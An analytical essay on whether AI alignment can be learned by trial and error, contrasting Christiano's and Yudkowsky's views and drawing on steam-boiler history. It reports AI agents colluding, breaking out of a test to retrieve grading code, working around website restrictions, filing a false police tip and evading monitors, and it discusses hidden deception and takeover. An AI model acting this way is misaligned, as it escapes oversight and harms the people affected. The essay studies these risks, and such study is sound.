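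Newton's laws were accurate enough to send people to the Moon. The relativistic correction to a spacecraft's momentum is less than one part in a billion at 11 kilometres a second, but 15% at half the speed of light. This shows that a very successful theory can fail with little warning in new conditions. Whether it fails depends on how different those conditions are, and nobody has a formula for how different the next AI model will be from the last.

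### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that developers must have alignment right by the first critical try, but complained that Yudkowsky often treated this as if they could learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He argued that researchers could already make progress without risking a catastrophe, by studying small models of alignment failures and by trying to understand networks well enough to satisfy standards they could not yet meet.

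He also doubted that developers would face a sudden jump in capability. They train AI continuously as it improves, so no method has to carry over directly from a very weak system to a very strong one. An AI that hid its abilities while waiting for a chance to attack would do badly in training, because training rewards impressive results. So people would see other AIs do slightly less impressive things before any AI could design molecular machines.

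Christiano thought that researchers could study deception in advance too, and he used Yudkowsky's argument about it against him. If developers fail to solve deception, they are doomed whether or not they saw the later problems. If they solve it, they can study those problems in AI systems that are not hiding them. This is a good reply as long as developers can tell whether they have solved deception. If they wrongly believe they have, they will trust results that they should doubt.

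Christiano conceded that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so "reality won't 'force us' to solve alignment until it's too late". An aircraft maker whose planes crash loses its customers, but a company could sell many copies of an AI that behaves well only while it has no better option. He concluded that this makes the problem much harder for institutions, though not much harder for scientists.

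He and others also expected AI to help. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that AI systems would eventually do most of the work on alignment. Yudkowsky replied that this was one of the most dangerous jobs to give them, because it would require an AI that could write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He was more open to an AI that proved theorems by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns.

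AI systems now write code, prove theorems and help with AI research, and none has taken control of the world. This gives Ngo's position limited support. He had asked how far beyond human ability such systems could get before they tried to take over, and their record so far is not enough to answer that.

### Whether the lessons carry over

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that developers can learn from weaker systems but cannot safely test the most dangerous ones. They disagree about how much of what developers learn from the weaker systems will apply to the most dangerous ones.

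Barak is optimistic that developers can learn from failure in time because AI becomes more capable gradually and companies put each new model to work. A realistic Bob would start as an intern, then manage a team, then perhaps run a real town and a province before he had a chance to run a country. A disaster could come without warning only if every version of Bob hid his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects failures to grow over time, from leaks of private data to real accidents, and thinks people could learn from each one. He admits that they might explain the failures away instead.

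In the discussion of Barak's post, defenders of the book replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. However small the steps, at some point people can no longer observe a failure and learn from it. One commenter imagined that AIs could reliably hide their intentions above some level of ability, X, but could take over only at a much higher level, Y. Developers could study deceptive AIs below X, but their methods would have to keep working up to Y. Between the two levels, a model that passed every test might be aligned or might be hiding its aims.

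Barak answered that a model would have little reason to wait for its successors to take over unless it cared about their success. Even critics who share Yudkowsky's concern accept that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expected a more powerful AI to replace it. If it failed, developers would have a warning. The size of the gap between X and Y therefore matters most if AIs with bad aims are willing to cooperate with one another.

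*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* quotes a post that gives a more recent version of the optimists' answer. According to the post, developers don't need the methods that worked on GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4. They only have to get safely from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then to GPT-5.5, and so on. This is probably the best answer available, because it describes what companies do, and each step gives them a new model to examine before the next.

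The argument has the same structure as the infusion pump's proof, in which a safe state always leads to another safe state. But the pump's proof covers every step in advance, while developers know only that their past steps went well. Suppose their methods have a 10% chance of failing with each new generation, and they catch 99% of the failures in time. Over ten generations, their chance of missing one is about 1%. If they catch 99% for nine generations and none in the tenth, it is about 11%, nearly all of it from the last generation. A commenter on the post argued that Anthropic's own reports justify less and less confidence in its models' alignment. The company's checks rely partly on evidence that its models are not capable enough to hide misalignment, and that evidence weakens as the models improve.

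Irving, the co-founder of Resolution, expects the break to come when models surpass the people supervising them, because training may then favour answers that only look right. He told Reed in an interview that companies have no evidence from beyond this point. He and Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had sketched their disagreement about it on a blackboard at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would continue to behave well as developers made it larger, but Irving was less confident of this. Irving added that when an experiment produces a weak model, developers notice and try again, but a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

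Irving thinks the companies' approach could work. Part of it is to have models supervise one another, and he illustrated his hopes for this with an example from Lyndon Johnson's time as US Senate majority leader. Johnson would watch senators leave the chamber and call a vote when enough of his opponents were out. An equally skilled rival could have pointed out the trick and had the rule changed. Similarly, an AI might expose another AI's trick that human supervisors would miss. Yudkowsky and Soares object that any plan for superintelligences to police one another must also work the first time.

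Barak's account suggests that Irving's break will come at different times for different skills, as models pass human level in each. Developers can already see how well they supervise models that outperform them at some kinds of mathematics or coding. This evidence is useful, but supervisors can check mathematics with proof assistants and code with tests, and they have no comparable way to check whether a long-term plan will do harm.

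Not knowing whether the lessons will carry over doesn't show that they won't. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI might take over but rejects Yudkowsky's view that a takeover is more than 98% likely. The argument about the first critical try shows that developers could fail and get no second chance. Yudkowsky needs further reasons to think their methods will fail before he can conclude that disaster is nearly certain.

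### High-pressure steam

Steam power is a well-documented example of a technology that spread before people understood it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson told its history in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt's engines ran on low-pressure steam. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and economical, but Watt thought the danger of explosions was unacceptable. After his patent expired in 1800, others built high-pressure engines and Watt could not stop them, so his refusal to develop the technology left it to less skilled engineers.

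Engineers soon learned a great deal about how steam drives an engine, but much less about the boiler, which was the part that exploded. They added valves to release excess pressure and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. According to Leveson, engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler until well after 1850, and they had badly misjudged the conditions in which people would use their engines.

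By one estimate, steamboat boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared explosions on western rivers with the distance people travelled. Their yearly figures give these averages:

| Period | Travel per year, in millions of person-miles | Explosions per year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per year |
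|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 90 | 3.4 | 38 | 18 |
| 1847–51 | 1,562 | 13.6 | 8.7 | 163 |
| 1853–60 | 2,594 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 72 |

Trial and error worked in the sense that the risk per mile fell by more than three-quarters between the first two periods, before any effective regulation. But travel increased about 17-fold, so annual deaths rose about ninefold. When a technology spreads quickly, failures can become more numerous and more severe even as the failure rate falls. If a single failure could be final, the total number of chances to fail would matter more than the rate.

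Much of the progress came from mechanics who made small improvements. One was a separate pump to feed water to the boiler in port, which many owners fitted in the years before 1852. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the original pump ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water level fell while the fire kept burning.

Deliberate experiments helped too, but slowly. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to blow up test boilers in a quarry. Its researchers disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. Their report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and people were still confused about the causes of explosions ten years later.

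In 1838 Congress required boiler inspections but set no standard for them, and Langlois and his colleagues found no effect. A stricter law in 1852 required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Langlois and his colleagues estimate that without this law the explosion rate in 1853 would have been more than four times as high, although other changes may explain part of the difference. They estimate that the 1860 rate would have been less than twice as high, because the earlier trend towards safety would have continued without the law.

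Testing a boiler with pressurised water is safe because water, unlike steam, hardly expands when the pressure drops, so a weak boiler leaks instead of exploding. Inspectors could therefore push a boiler beyond the pressure at which, filled with steam, it would have exploded and killed people. AI developers have no equivalent test. The nearest is to give a model a fake opportunity to do serious harm, which works only if the model does not detect that the opportunity is fake.

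AI resembles early steam power in its rapid spread, in Watt's dilemma about competitors, and in having safeguards that nobody fully understands. The differences are at least as important. Boiler failures were easier to learn from in some ways. A burst boiler destroyed one boat and left evidence for everyone else, and boilers obeyed the same physics in 1860 as in 1830 and could not deceive inspectors about their defects. But AI developers can rerun a faulty model, read the records of what it did, change every copy they control, and share their findings with the whole field in a day.

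### The incidents of 2026

A Lawfare review of the 2025 book listed three questions that the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Events in 2026 provide some evidence, but the two sides predict many of the same things. People who trust trial and error expect small failures first, followed by corrections that work. Yudkowsky also expects corrections to seem to work, until AI becomes capable enough to get round them. A year of visible failures and successful repairs would therefore favour neither side by much. Better evidence would be how quickly people noticed the failures, and whether they corrected the cause or only blocked the result.

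The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported the following month that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers and retrieve private grading code.

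OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and it was the kind of failure Barak had predicted, serious and visible but well before AI could take over the world. The agents left enough evidence for METR to reconstruct within weeks what they had done, but nobody stopped them before they had organised themselves and got in. Hundreds of agents also cooperated without permission, which makes it harder to assume that misaligned AIs would act separately. However, they were trying to do well on a test, not waiting for a chance to seize power. OpenAI can isolate its agents better next time, but this would not show that they had become less willing to break out.

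Anthropic reported in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude hit a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune, they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

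Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This sensible precaution removed the opportunity for the behaviour but didn't change the underlying tendency. The delay is more worrying than the tip, because developers must notice a failure before they can learn from it. Sabotage by an AI that is trying not to be caught would be much harder to notice than a false message on a public website.

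### How well corrections work

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) provides the best recent evidence that failures can be corrected. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

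Christiano had predicted that AI would speed up work of this kind, while Yudkowsky had thought in 2021 that relying on AI for it was too dangerous. The result supports Christiano's prediction for problems that researchers can measure. An agent that can measure a failure can try many remedies and keep whatever reduces it. Researchers can measure deception in a small model that hides it poorly, but they may not be able to measure it in a model that knows how they will try.

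AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, while *TASTE* estimates that a person would agree 77% of the time. Random guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to chance and one scored below it. Automated researchers may therefore be very productive but still need people to decide which problems matter, which is hardest for failures that nobody has seen yet.

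Driving measured failures towards zero also carries a danger. One participant in the discussion of Barak's post said that near-zero failure rates in current safety tests would make the companies' plans more believable. Another warned that researchers who think this way will treat any fall in the rates as progress. If a model learns to recognise a test, its failure rate will fall whether or not its behaviour elsewhere has improved.

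### Less visibility and less time

Trial and error would become less reliable if failures became harder to see. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that this is happening. It found that leading models in general, like the OpenAI models Pachocki had described, do more reasoning without writing it down and can better control what they write when asked to. When researchers told them to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

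This finding favours Yudkowsky and Irving more than the incidents do, because it concerns the ability to notice failures, which developers need in order to learn from them. The models were following instructions, so the experiments show what they can do, not that they intend to deceive anyone. The institute also measured the decline while models were still fairly weak, as Christiano would have expected. But it concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning, so the early warning is useful only if developers find a replacement or slow down.

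Developers may have less time to learn from failures than they used to. In November 2026, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. At that rate, if a failure goes unnoticed for two months, the models improve in that time about as much as they previously did in four. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, so this may not be true of the whole industry.

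Faster progress does not by itself favour either side of the debate. Christiano expected AI to speed up safety research along with everything else, and if safety research and AI development both go twice as fast, developers are no worse off relative to the problem. The August study suggests that some safety research can keep pace, but waiting for rare failures in real use, independent investigations and passing laws probably can't. Outsiders may also learn less than they need to. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

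In a comment on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky told Christiano that his main worry was whether anyone could test their disagreement before the mission-critical stage. Researchers could run a partial test by choosing a task at which a model already outperforms its supervisors and hiding the correct answers from both. They could then apply a safety method developed on weaker models, without changing it, and use the hidden answers to measure how often the model misled its supervisors. Resolution sets out plans for scaled-down experiments to study problems that arise above human level.

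If methods repeatedly failed such tests, that would be strong evidence that lessons from weaker systems do not carry over to stronger ones. Repeated success would be good evidence that supervisors can manage a model that knows more than they do. It would be weaker evidence that they can manage a model with a real chance to escape their control, because no safe experiment can give a model that chance.
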